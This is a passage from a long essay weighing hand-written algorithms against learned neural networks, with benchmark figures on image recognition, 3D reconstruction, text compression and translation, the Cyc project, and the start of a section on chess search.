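| Scattering, dictionary, larger classifier | Dictionary, a layer before it and classifier | 81.0% |
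| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | All weights | 87.6% |
| ResNet-152 | All weights | 94.1% |

More recent work shows that people can write the filters in a modern network as formulas. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny is a convolutional network that holds hundreds of filtered versions of the picture, called channels. Each of its blocks filters every channel separately and then mixes them. Earlier researchers had sorted millions of trained filters from networks of this kind and found that eight were nearly enough to replace them all. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced these eight with formulas for blurring, sharpening and measuring changes in brightness. The network's first guess was then the right label 82.5% of the time, about a quarter of a percentage point less than the original.

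This is a success for explicit mathematics, but the filters are a small part of the network. In a block with 384 channels, the 7 × 7 filters have about 19,000 weights and the mixing layers have about 1.2 million, so the formulas replace less than 2% of the block's weights. The rest determine which combinations of edges and blurs indicate a dog, and Lindeberg and colleagues set those weights by training.

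### Where explicit methods remain in use

Learned networks still dominate image recognition in 2026. The main designs are convolutional networks, such as ConvNeXt, and transformers. Many LLMs can also describe photographs. No hand-designed method comes close on open-ended pictures. The best system in the table without learned features or a large trained classifier scores more than 36 points below ResNet-152, a network from 2015.

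Hand-written algorithms do well when someone can control what the camera sees. A QR code has a square target in three of its corners, and a straight line through the centre of a target crosses dark and light stripes with widths in the ratio 1:1:3:1:1. A program can search for that ratio, work out the angle of the code and read its cells. Error-correcting arithmetic then recovers data from damaged parts. The rule is short and quick to run, and people know it exactly because they invented the code. Roboticists use printed markers for the same reason.

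Hand-written code can work better than a neural network in a factory, where engineers can use lighting and a fixed camera to keep unusual cases out of the scene. For example, a machine that rejects short bolts can pass each one in front of a bright panel. The program marks every pixel below a set brightness as bolt and measures the length of the dark shape. This takes about a million comparisons for a one-megapixel picture, while ResNet-50, a mid-sized network, needs around 4 billion multiplications for a much smaller picture. An engineer can also check the length limit directly. The method stops working if the bolts overlap or the lamp fails, and it would be little help in finding scratches, which can have any shape.

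### Shortcuts and altered images

A common objection to learned networks is that they get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet often identified the tench, a fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. They also scrambled photographs, keeping local textures but destroying the overall shapes. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

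Results like this led many researchers to believe that convolutional networks depend mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the usual tests were misleading because they forced networks to choose between conflicting cues. The team suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that the networks depended mostly on local shape. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence considerably. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

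Systems with hand-designed features can also rely on shortcuts. Bach and colleagues compared a Fisher-vector system with a neural network on photographs in 20 categories, and calculated how much each part of a picture contributed to each system's score. The two were almost equally accurate on horses, at 80.5% and 81.6%. But the Fisher-vector system relied largely on a copyright tag in the corner of many horse pictures, while the network's score came from the horse. For boats, the Fisher-vector system relied mostly on the water. Across all categories, the Fisher-vector system's average precision was 60.0% and the network's was 72.1%.

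The comparison was not quite fair, because the network had trained on ImageNet first and then on a different edition of the photograph collection, where the tag may have been less common. The result still shows that a system can pick up a shortcut when only its vocabulary and classifier are learned. No programmer would write a rule that identifies horses by a copyright tag, so a fully hand-written recogniser would avoid that mistake, but nobody has written one that recognises horses nearly as well as a learned one.

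The hand-designed method was no more robust to new photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The share of correct first guesses fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best network, from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet and from 35.1% to 24.1% for Fisher vectors. The drops are similar in percentage points, but the Fisher-vector system lost almost a third of its correct answers and the best network lost about an eighth. The researchers wrote their own Fisher-vector program, which was much less accurate than the 2012 contest entries, so a better version might have lost a smaller share. They attributed the drops mainly to slightly harder pictures, since the ranking of the systems hardly changed.

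## Reconstructing a scene in three dimensions from photographs

A computer can use a set of photographs of a building to work out where the camera stood for each one and where points on the walls lie in space. Hand-written methods should be at their strongest here, because projection follows exact geometry. Light travels in a straight line from a point to the camera, and a short formula gives the pixel where it lands, though a reconstruction program has to work backwards from the pixels. Hand-written programs still give the most precise results when the photographs overlap well, but networks now do far better when there are few photographs or little texture. Some of the best systems combine the two.

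### The classical pipeline

The classical method is called structure from motion. Its best-known program is COLMAP, which Schönberger and Frahm released as free software with *Structure-from-Motion Revisited* (2016). COLMAP has built a model of central Rome from 21,000 photographs.

The program first finds distinctive points in each photograph, such as the corner of a window, and describes them with SIFT, the hand-designed descriptor used in older image recognisers. It then matches similar descriptors across photographs. Many of these matches are wrong because different windows look alike.

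Random sampling removes most of the wrong matches. If the focal lengths are known, five correct matches are enough to calculate the second camera's direction and rotation relative to the first. The program repeatedly picks five matches at random, does this calculation and counts how many other matches fit the result. Correct matches all fit the same result, but wrong ones rarely agree with each other. If half of the matches are correct, five random ones are all correct about once in 32 tries, so the chance that 200 tries all fail is about 0.2%.

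COLMAP starts from two photographs and adds the rest one at a time. As the model grows, it repeatedly adjusts the cameras and points together, a step called bundle adjustment. The aim is to minimise the reprojection error, the distance between where a point appears in a photograph and where the current model would put it:

E = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢⱼ − π(RᵢXⱼ + tᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢⱼ is the pixel where point j appears in photograph i, and Xⱼ is the point's estimated position in space. The rotation Rᵢ and shift tᵢ convert that position into coordinates relative to camera i. The function π is the projection formula,

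π(X, Y, Z) = (fX/Z, fY/Z)

where Z is the distance in front of the camera and f is the focal length in pixels. Practical programs give less weight to large errors, so that a few leftover wrong matches do not distort the model.

For example, suppose two cameras with f = 1,000 point the same way, and the second is 0.5 m to the right of the first. A window corner appears at (200, 100) in the first picture and at (100, 100) in the second, measured in pixels from the centre. If the model places the corner at (1.2, 0.6, 6), in metres from the first camera, its projection matches the first picture. Relative to the second camera, the point is at (0.7, 0.6, 6), which projects to (116.7, 100), an error of 16.7 pixels. Moving the corner to (1, 0.5, 5) makes both errors zero.

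Geometry gives less precise distances for faraway points. In the same example, a one-pixel matching error changes the estimated distance from 5 m to 5.05 m, or from 50 m to 55.6 m. Photographs also don't reveal absolute size, because doubling every distance, including the gap between the cameras, leaves both pictures unchanged.

People wrote every rule in this pipeline, apart from tuned thresholds. Its weakness is bundle adjustment, which needs a good starting point because it improves a model in small steps. *Deep Bundle Adjustment* (2026) describes it as brittle when cameras are close together, surfaces are plain or structures repeat. __RicG__ made a similar objection to gradient descent, but here it applies to the hand-written method.

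### Predicting the camera's position directly

An early alternative was to train a network on photographs of one place until it could output the camera's position and orientation for a new photograph of that place. Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, showed that the last layer of these networks calculates a weighted sum,

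pose = b + α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₙPₙ

The base poses P stay fixed after training, and the weights α depend on the photograph. If all the training cameras stood on a line, the network can fit them with base poses along that line, but then it can't place a camera anywhere else. The researchers tested this by training two networks on pictures from a ride up an escalator. Given pictures from the ride down in another lane, both networks placed the camera on or close to the upward path. Active Search, a geometric method that matches points to a 3D model, handled the change well.

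More training data made the two networks more accurate, but they still had much larger errors than Active Search. The team rendered pictures of a shop front from a computer model, so they knew every camera position exactly. The networks had median errors of 1.19 m and 1.07 m with 203 training pictures, and 0.68 m and 0.33 m with 9,412. Active Search had an error of 1 cm with the original 203 pictures.

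No published network of this kind consistently beat a simple hand-designed lookup, which finds the most similar training photograph and returns the position it was taken from. In a building with large blank walls, where Sattler and colleagues expected learned methods to do better, the lookup's median error was 1.08 m, compared with 1.31 to 1.87 m for the networks.

Sattler and colleagues attributed the gap to the geometric methods' use of the laws of projection. Their analysis allowed that a network could learn accurate positions with enough data and a suitable design. Each of these networks learned a single place, so its training did little to favor rules that hold everywhere.

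### DUSt3R, VGGT and VGGT-Ω

In *DUSt3R*, Wang, Leroy and colleagues (2023) changed the network's output to the position in space of the point shown at each pixel. The camera's position can be calculated from these points. DUSt3R works on scenes that were not in its training data, but it handles only two photographs at a time, so for larger sets a separate optimisation step has to align the pairs.

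Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained VGGT, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights that takes up to hundreds of photographs and outputs the camera parameters and the distance to every pixel in one run. Training took nine days on 64 graphics processors. They tested it with ten photographs per scene from RealEstate10K, a collection that neither VGGT nor the other learned methods had trained on. VGGT scored 85.3 in 0.2 seconds, DUSt3R scored 67.7 in about 7 seconds, and a version of COLMAP that used learned point detection and matching scored 45.2 in about 15 seconds.

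The score measures errors in rotation and direction between pairs of cameras. It is the percentage of pairs with an error below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds up to 30°, so an answer that is wrong by 10° still gets most of the credit. Reconstructing a scene from ten random frames is also difficult for COLMAP, so the result is better evidence that VGGT is robust than that it is precise.

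The successor, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the gap in precision. The team trained versions with 0.2 to 10 billion weights on more than 15 times as much labelled data. For the one-billion-weight version, raising the number of training sequences from about two thousand to two million reduced the average error in point positions by almost three quarters. VGGT-Ω also handles moving people and cars, whereas classical methods assume the scene stays still.

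### Built-in and learned geometry

VGGT contains very little explicit geometry. It is a fairly standard transformer whose layers alternate between processing each photograph separately and comparing all of them. The training program uses much more geometry, expressing every target position relative to the first camera and fixing the scale of the scene. For VGGT-Ω, it also uses the projection formula to calculate points from the predicted cameras and distances, then penalises errors in those points.

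Many of the correct answers used in training also come from hand-written programs. The VGGT-Ω team used COLMAP's bundle adjustment to find the cameras, and got 0.8 million labelled sequences from about 40 million videos. The networks are partly trained on cases that COLMAP solved, but they can still learn to handle cases that it can't, because COLMAP can use a whole video for its answer while the network sees at most 24 frames during training.

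The networks also seem to learn part of the classical method. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) reports that the middle layers of VGGT match points between photographs. Those layers also contain information about epipolar geometry, the rule that a point seen in one photograph must lie on a particular line in another.

### Independent tests of accuracy and speed

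Sattler returned to the comparison seven years after his first study, in *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026). He and his co-authors tested networks built by other groups on 25 scenes with camera positions known to the millimetre. The percentages below are the share of cameras each system placed within both limits. GLOMAP is a classical program that estimates all the cameras together instead of adding them one by one. π³ and Depth Anything 3 are networks similar to VGGT.

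| System | Within 1° and 5 cm | Within 5° and 10 cm | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 10.8% | 44.3% | 2.1 s |
| π³ | 22.4% | 62.4% | 2.7 s |
| Depth Anything 3 | 47.2% | 78.4% | 2.5 s |
| VGGT-Ω | 55.5% | 84.6% | 2.0 s |
| COLMAP | 77.4% | 83.1% | 87.5 s |
| GLOMAP | 77.3% | 83.4% | 64.8 s |

Under the strict limits, COLMAP led VGGT by 67 percentage points and VGGT-Ω by 22, but VGGT-Ω was slightly ahead of COLMAP under the looser limits. The two networks appeared little more than a year apart. These scenes suit classical programs because the photographs overlap well and the lighting is steady.

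The networks are much faster, but they probably don't do less computation. For 35 photographs, comparing 8,192 SIFT descriptors per picture across every pair of pictures takes about 5 trillion multiplications, which is probably most of COLMAP's work. VGGT divides each picture into about 900 patches and applies most of its weights to every patch, which takes roughly 30 trillion multiplications, not counting the comparisons between patches. Graphics processors can do most of VGGT's work in parallel, whereas COLMAP has to add pictures in sequence. __RicG__ had worried about this advantage of networks on existing hardware.

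*GASE* (2026), a system that builds simulated environments for robots, compared three networks with COLMAP and chose COLMAP because its reconstructions were more precise.

### Few photographs, blank walls and large collections

Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys (2026), in *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction*, tested the conditions in which each approach fails. Schönberger wrote COLMAP and co-authored *VGGT-Ω*. The scores below are calculated like VGGT's, but with thresholds only up to 10°. The classical system is GLOMAP with SIFT, and GLUEMAP is the team's own hybrid.

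| Photographs | Classical | π³ | π³ with bundle adjustment | GLUEMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 5 pictures | 57.0 | 73.0 | 77.6 | 77.8 |
| Landmarks, full collections | 90.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 89.1 |
| Single objects, 10 pictures | 36.3 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| Single objects, 40 pictures | 65.9 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| Large sites, thousands of pictures | 12.4 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 59.1 |

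When there are few photographs or the surfaces are plain, the classical program finds too few matching points between images to determine the cameras' positions and orientations. The projection formula is still correct, but many different scenes would fit the same pixels. A network can choose among them because it has learned what rooms and objects usually look like.

Adding more pictures of the landmarks improved the classical program's results but worsened π³'s. Pan and colleagues think that comparing every picture with every other makes it harder for a network to tell relevant information from irrelevant, especially when parts of a building look alike. In a test with several rooms, π³ placed some on top of each other.

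Memory also limits VGGT. Wang and colleagues found that its main network used 3.6 GB for ten pictures and 40.6 GB for 200. A faster variant, *VGG-T³* (2026), processes 1,000 pictures 11.6 times as fast, but it is less accurate than the full method when the cameras are far apart. Classical programs can run on larger collections, but the classical program did poorly too on the large sites in the table, which had between about 6,600 and 9,300 pictures each.

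The two approaches also fail in different ways. *An Evaluation of DUSt3R/MASt3R/VGGT 3D Reconstruction on Photogrammetric Aerial Blocks* (2025) tested them on aerial photographs that overlapped by only 10%. The networks returned a position for every camera, but the positions from DUSt3R and its successor MASt3R were off by more than 100 m. VGGT was more accurate than those two but less accurate than COLMAP. COLMAP sometimes returns no position, which a surveyor may prefer to one that is wrong by 100 m.

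### Geometric refinement after a network

Bundle adjustment usually improves a network's output. It raised VGGT's score on RealEstate10K from 85.3 to 93.5 but increased the running time from 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. It also helps the much stronger VGGT-Ω. Meza and colleagues used the estimated cameras to build models of nine scenes, then compared rendered views with real photographs. They measured similarity in decibels, where an extra 6 decibels means about half the typical pixel error.

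| Source of the cameras | Average similarity | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 21.7 dB | 0.5 min |
| COLMAP | 27.6 dB | 14.1 min |
| VGGT-Ω with SIFT matching and bundle adjustment | 28.1 dB | 6.3 min |

The refined network beat COLMAP on all nine scenes, but part of its speed advantage depends on COLMAP's settings. With 2,048 points per picture instead of 8,192, COLMAP took 4.2 minutes on average and lost at most about half a decibel on eight of the scenes, but more than 7 decibels on the ninth.

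The gains were less consistent on another collection of 21 scenes, where the team refined the output of a version of π³ that processes pictures in chunks. Refinement improved every scene, but the result beat COLMAP's on only 12 and took longer than COLMAP on 18. Refinement can also make a network's answer worse. In the test with several rooms, bundle adjustment reduced π³'s score, measured with thresholds up to 20°, from 51.4 to 43.4 on the pictures with the most overlap. If the network has placed two rooms on top of each other, small adjustments are unlikely to separate them.

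GLUEMAP avoids some of these errors by using π³ only on small groups of pictures. Learned networks first choose pictures that probably show the same place and reject lookalikes. π³ then reconstructs each group, and hand-written code combines the groups into one model. The final bundle adjustment uses SIFT matches and points that π³ predicted, so the network's estimates still constrain the positions of blank areas. On low-overlap pictures of several rooms, GLUEMAP scored 92.4, compared with 49.8 for π³ and 1.8 for the classical program.

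GLUEMAP's explicit refinement step, bundle adjustment, matters most for precision. On the scenes with millimetre-accurate camera positions, and with thresholds only up to 1°, GLUEMAP scored 20.3 before bundle adjustment and 53.0 after it. The classical program scored 45.6 and π³ alone 13.2. This fits the earlier prediction, since code applies a short, known rule and networks supply information missing from the photographs.

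Some researchers are trying to move refinement into the network as well. *BA-T* (2026) replaces some of a network's large layers with a compact block, modelled on bundle adjustment, that runs repeatedly and uses no explicit solver. This could save time, since a separate solver adds considerable computation. But the block would have to learn to minimise an error that the projection formula already defines exactly.

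## Predicting and translating text

Grammar books describe many of the regularities of language, but nobody has written down a rule that takes the start of a sentence and gives the likely next word. LLMs learn to make that prediction, so a hand-written program that replaced them would have to make it too. Data compression can test how well a program predicts text, because better predictions let it store the text in fewer bits. Contests have measured this on the same text for 20 years.

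### Turning predictions into bits

Suppose a sentence begins with "the". A program gives "dog" a probability of 1/8 as the next word, and then gives "barked" a probability of 1/4. Together, the two words have a probability of 1/32. A method called arithmetic coding gives every possible word a slice of the numbers between 0 and 1, as wide as the word's probability. Say the slice for "dog" runs from 0.5 to 0.625. The coder divides that slice among the words that could come next, and "barked" gets the first quarter, from 0.5 to 0.53125. In binary, the numbers in that range are exactly those that begin 0.10000, so the five bits 10000 identify both words. In general,

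number of bits = −log₂(probability)

and −log₂(1/32) = 5. A program with no information about English, which treated 50,000 words as equally likely, would need about 31 bits for the same two words.

To recover the text, the decompressor makes the same predictions, finds that the number falls in the slice for "dog" and repeats the process for the next word. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that arithmetic coding adds at most about two bits to the ideal length of a whole file, so the compressed size depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions. The loss that LLM training reduces is the average number of bits this method would use, so a model with a lower loss on a text can store that text in fewer bits (*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, 2024).

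Any compressor can also serve as a predictor. If adding "e" to a text lengthens the compressed file by 2 bits and adding "q" lengthens it by 9, the compressor in effect assigns "e" 2⁷ = 128 times the probability of "q". Delétang and colleagues used this method to complete partial photographs with gzip, a common compression program, and with Chinchilla, an LLM with 70 billion weights. The gzip completions were much noisier than Chinchilla's.

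Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argued that predicting text is as hard as AI, and that ideal compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. A good predictor has to give "recognize speech" a higher probability than "reckon eyes peach", which sounds almost the same, and be able to complete "the capital of Mongolia is".

### A gigabyte of Wikipedia

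Two compression contests use the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file from March 2006. Matt Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in March 2026, accepts programs that run on any hardware. The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter set up in 2006, pays for new records but limits programs to 10 GB of memory and about 50 hours on one core of the test machine, with no graphics processor or outside data. Both contests add the size of the program to the size of the compressed file, so any data stored in the decompressor counts toward the total. Each total is therefore an upper limit on the description length of the text.

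The figures below come from Mahoney's benchmark. People ran the programs on different machines, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Program | Method | Total size, million bytes | Time to decompress | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Dictionary | 322.6 | 17 seconds | 2 MB |
| xz | Dictionary | 197.4 | 20 seconds | 6 GB |
| ppmd | Counts of what follows recent letters | 184.0 | 15 minutes | 0.3 GB |
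| lstm-compress | Small network | 174.0 | 26 hours | 9 MB |
| fx2-cmix | Mixture of models | 110.4 | 76 hours | 9 GB |
| cmix | Mixture of models | 108.2 | 177 hours | 31 GB |
| nncp | Large network, on a graphics processor | 107.3 | 66 hours | 8 GB |

Dictionary methods look for repeated text. The second time "Treaty of Versailles" appears, the program stores an instruction to copy 20 characters from a certain distance back. These methods are entirely hand-written, and nothing in them is specific to English. gzip can look back only 32 kilobytes, while xz can find repeats from anywhere in the file, which probably explains much of the gap between them.

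ppmd counts which letters have followed the last few letters so far. After "elephan", the next letter has almost always been "t". If the program has not met a long sequence before, it falls back on a shorter one. A person wrote these rules, but the counts come from the text.

The mixtures descend from PAQ, a family of compressors that Mahoney started. In PAQ, Mahoney explains, many models independently predict the next bit, and a neural network combines their predictions. In its basic form, the combined probability that the next bit is 1 is

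p = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ), where sᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here pᵢ is the probability from model i, and s turns it into a score that is large when the model is nearly certain. After each bit, gradient descent adjusts the weights of this one-layer network:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η · (bit − p) · sᵢ

Models that predict well in the current kind of text gain influence.

Designing the models takes most of the human effort. *fx-cmix*, which won the Hutter Prize in February 2024, recognises brackets, quotation marks, lists, links and the columns of tables, and keeps separate statistics for each. Tracking columns helps because an entry in a table often resembles the one above it. Its successor, *fx2-cmix*, added some language processing and a new order for the articles. It holds the current record of 110.8 million bytes, according to the Hutter Prize's page *500'000€ Prize for Compressing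 Human Knowledge*. This is slightly more than the figure in the table because the prize also counts the size of the compressor. The record is only 5% below the best result of 2019.

nncp, by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, uses a transformer with about 199 million weights. Those weights would take up about 400 MB if Bellard stored them at two bytes each, nearly four times the size of the whole entry. But he doesn't store them. The network starts with weights that contain no information about the text, predicts the next piece, learns from the result and moves on. The decompressor repeats the same training in the same order, so it has the same weights at every step. The program takes up only 0.6 MB. As with AlphaZero, a short training procedure stands in for the large network.

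### How close the hand-designed mixtures come

cmix is less than 1% behind nncp, which is closer than any hand-designed system came to the best networks on ImageNet. The order has also changed. In 2019 the first version of nncp needed 125.8 million bytes and cmix needed 115.9 million. nncp took the lead in 2021, when Bellard switched to a transformer. On the first 100 million bytes alone, cmix still produces a compressed file 2% smaller, so nncp's advantage appears only with more text.

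cmix is a hybrid of hand-written rules and learned statistics. Its rules are explicit and its program takes up less than 0.3 MB, which makes this look like good evidence for __RicG__. But the rules mostly determine which statistics to collect, and those statistics fill 31 GB of memory while cmix runs. cmix is also no faster than nncp, although nncp uses a graphics processor and probably performs more operations in total.

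cmix has also contained a recurrent network, which reads text in sequence and keeps a running memory, since 2016. The version that introduced it was 1.0% smaller than the one before and took 51% longer to compress the file. Other changes may have contributed, but at this scale the hand-designed models seem to do most of the work. A later version was 3.6% smaller, helped by a better order for the articles, so arranging the data well was worth more than adding the network.

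Some of that progress may have little to do with language. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, warns that winning systems often exploit the file's formatting and Wikipedia's conventions, and suspects that recent entries are heavily tuned to this one file. An article order chosen for these articles, for example, would be useless for compressing a newspaper. Nobody knows how much the systems learn about syntax or meaning.

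Newer entries still depend on learned components. *cmix-obias*, an undated submission to the prize, makes the older code faster and uses the time saved for a larger recurrent network. It also includes a tiny network trained in advance, with 23,002 bytes of weights. The prize's page lists no award for it. In March 2026 Byron Knoll, who wrote cmix, released jax-compress, which relies on a network and needs about 113.4 million bytes.

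### Counting the weights of a pretrained model

An LLM's weights are trained before compression begins, and the decompressor needs all of them. Delétang and colleagues measured compressed size as a percentage of the original billion bytes, both with and without counting the program and its weights.

| Compressor | Text only | Program and weights included |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2, the method in xz | 23.0% | 23.0% |
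| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, which is far too large to be worth using on a single gigabyte of text. At the rates in the table, its output is smaller than LZMA2's by 14.7% of the original size, so the space saved would equal the size of the weights after about 950 GB of similar text.

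The first column may overstate how well the LLMs compress text, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and it may have memorised some of these articles. But Delétang and colleagues gave it only 2,048 bytes at a time, so it could not use anything from earlier in the file. The second column understates the LLMs' performance because it counts the full size of the weights against one encyclopedia extract, even though the weights also hold unrelated knowledge, such as what the model learned about programming from the computer code in its training data. When the weights are not counted, Chinchilla also compressed pictures better than PNG and recorded speech better than FLAC, although engineers designed those formats for images and sound. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, so it must have learned some general ability to pick up patterns from the data in front of it.

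Delétang and colleagues also trained small transformers and found that each amount of text had a best model size, beyond which extra weights took up more bytes than they saved. The best size grew with the amount of text, as one would expect from Feldman's long tail. In a larger collection, more of the rare names and facts appear often enough to be worth storing.

A contest in 2026 applied the same accounting to network design. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people competed to build the best language model whose code and weights fitted into 16 MB, with ten minutes of training on eight graphics processors. The best score fell from 1.22 bits per byte to about 1.06 in eight weeks. The gains came from better training, storing each weight in fewer bits and changing the network's design. One successful entry added a lookup table for pairs of neighbouring tokens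 (words or parts of words), much like the counts in older compressors. Most entrants used AI systems to write code. These systems improved networks instead of replacing them with grammar, but the contest asked for better networks, so it is weak evidence about AI-written programs.

### Translation by rules

Programmers who built text compressors wrote rules for collecting statistics, but hardly any facts about words. Those who built translation systems tried to include those facts as well.

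A rule-based translator usually works in three steps. It analyses the sentence, replaces the words and structure with those of the other language, and then adds the correct endings. To translate "I like the red house" into Spanish, it must look up each word and identify "the red house" as the object. A special rule for "like" then makes the house the subject, because the Spanish verb "gustar" means "to please". Another rule moves the adjective after the noun, and a third makes the article and the adjective feminine. The result is "Me gusta la casa roja". A linguist can inspect every step and correct the rule that caused a mistake.

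Translation is difficult when grammar does not settle which meaning of a word is intended. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen is an enclosure for a small child, because boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought a translation program would need something like a universal encyclopedia to make such choices, and he considered it hopeless to try to supply one.

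In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences, limited to 250 words and six rules. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most American funding ended. Work continued on a smaller scale. The company SYSTRAN built large dictionaries and rule sets over several decades, and the European Commission used its system from the 1970s. Canada's Météo system translated weather forecasts from English into French until 2001, with little human correction. Forecasts use few words and repeat the same sentence patterns, so people could write down nearly everything the program needed.

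In the late 1980s, a group at IBM replaced the rules with probabilities estimated from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e that maximised

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor measures how likely e is as English, and the second measures how likely f is as a translation of e. IBM's researchers still designed the formula, but the program learned which words corresponded.

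As late as 2009, human judges in the annual WMT evaluation of translation systems still ranked some commercial rule-based systems among the best for English into German. But statistical systems improved with more translated text, while rule sets became harder to maintain as they grew because new rules interfered with old ones. Google replaced SYSTRAN's rule-based technology with its own statistical system in 2007, and began replacing that with neural networks in 2016. Its engineers reported that the neural network made about 60% fewer errors than the statistical system on simple sentences in several language pairs.

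LLMs now lead in machine translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems on texts they chose to be difficult. Most entrants used LLMs, usually with extra training for translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM, was the best system overall and beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. The human reference translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. A reference is just one translation, so this does not mean that machines beat good translators in the other nine.

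The organisers also found that automatic scores could be misleading. One system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it well below the best systems. Even the leading systems had trouble with non-standard spelling and grammar, specialised terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Literary texts were the easiest material to translate and speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors.

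### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had thought hopeless. His project, Cyc, employed people to enter common-sense knowledge in a formal language, including facts too obvious to appear in a printed encyclopedia. Lenat estimated in 1986 that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc was still unfinished, after more than 1,000 person-years of work and roughly 25 million assertions.

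Cyc could connect facts in ways that a keyword search could not. In one demonstration, it answered a request for a picture of a happy person with a photograph of a man watching his daughter learn to walk, although the caption did not mention happiness. Cyc could derive the answer from statements such as that parents love their children, that people are pleased when someone they love achieves something, and that learning to walk is an achievement. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to turn questions about heart patients into database searches.

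Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn mostly by reading. It never reached that point, and it never handled ordinary text nearly as well as today's LLMs do. Cycorp, the company that developed it, published few results on public tests, so nobody can say exactly how large the gap is. Part of the difficulty was that most common-sense rules have exceptions. Birds usually fly, for example, but penguins don't, and parents are usually close to their children, but some are estranged. Cyc's staff had to write many of these exceptions too, and define separate contexts in which different things were true.

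Cyc's 25 million assertions made it no more compact than many neural networks, so it is better evidence about whether people can write the knowledge down than about whether a short description of that knowledge exists. If an AI system did the writing instead, it would still have to decide which exceptions mattered, and someone would have to test whether the resulting program understood text better than the AI that wrote it.

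### The case for explicit grammar and knowledge

Lenat defended explicit knowledge until the end of his life. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he argued that a system should be able to show the steps and sources behind each answer. Cyc can do that, whereas an LLM's explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer. This is an advantage in medicine or law, but a person checking the steps will find an error only if they notice the false statement or missing exception. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine the two approaches, using explicit reasoning to check an LLM's fluent but unreliable output.

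Explicit grammar can also help translate languages with little written text. Linguists have used Apertium, a free platform for rule-based translation, to build translators for North Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia. They needed a dictionary and a grammar, not millions of translated sentences. LLMs can now compete here too, since they can read a grammar book as part of their input. Researchers have tried this with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated examples and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. This is evidence against the idea that a grammar helps an LLM as it helps a linguist, but we can infer little from it about programs with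 the grammar written into their code.

Linguists who believe that people are born with some knowledge of grammar often point to how little language children hear. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while a large LLM may train on more than 10 trillion, about 100,000 times as many. This gap is strong evidence that there are ways to learn language from much less data. It does not show that the child ends up with only a compact set of rules, because the child also stores tens of thousands of words and many facts about the world.

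The evidence favours learned systems for general text, more clearly in translation than in compression. When compressing one gigabyte of text with no outside data, human-designed models of context nearly match a neural network. Nobody has found a set of hand-written rules that competes with learned systems when a large supply of text is available. Rules remain a sensible choice for text as restricted as a weather forecast, for a language with a well-documented grammar but few translations, or for decisions that someone must be able to trace.

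## Choosing moves in chess

The rules of chess fit on a page, unlike the common sense that Cyc's staff never finished writing down. A program can work out the exact position that any sequence of moves leads to. It can't follow every sequence to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. Herd divided human planning the same way, saying that the search is simple and its power comes from the estimates. In chess, engineers can change how a program makes its estimates without changing its search, then measure the difference over thousands of games.

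### Alpha-beta search

A practical chess search works like the exhaustive search described earlier, except that it usually stops before the end of the game. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has three replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth +1, +3 and +2 pawns to White. Black would choose the first, so A is worth +1. The first reply to B leads to a position worth −2. B is therefore worth at most −2, whatever the other two replies are worth, so the program skips them and plays A.

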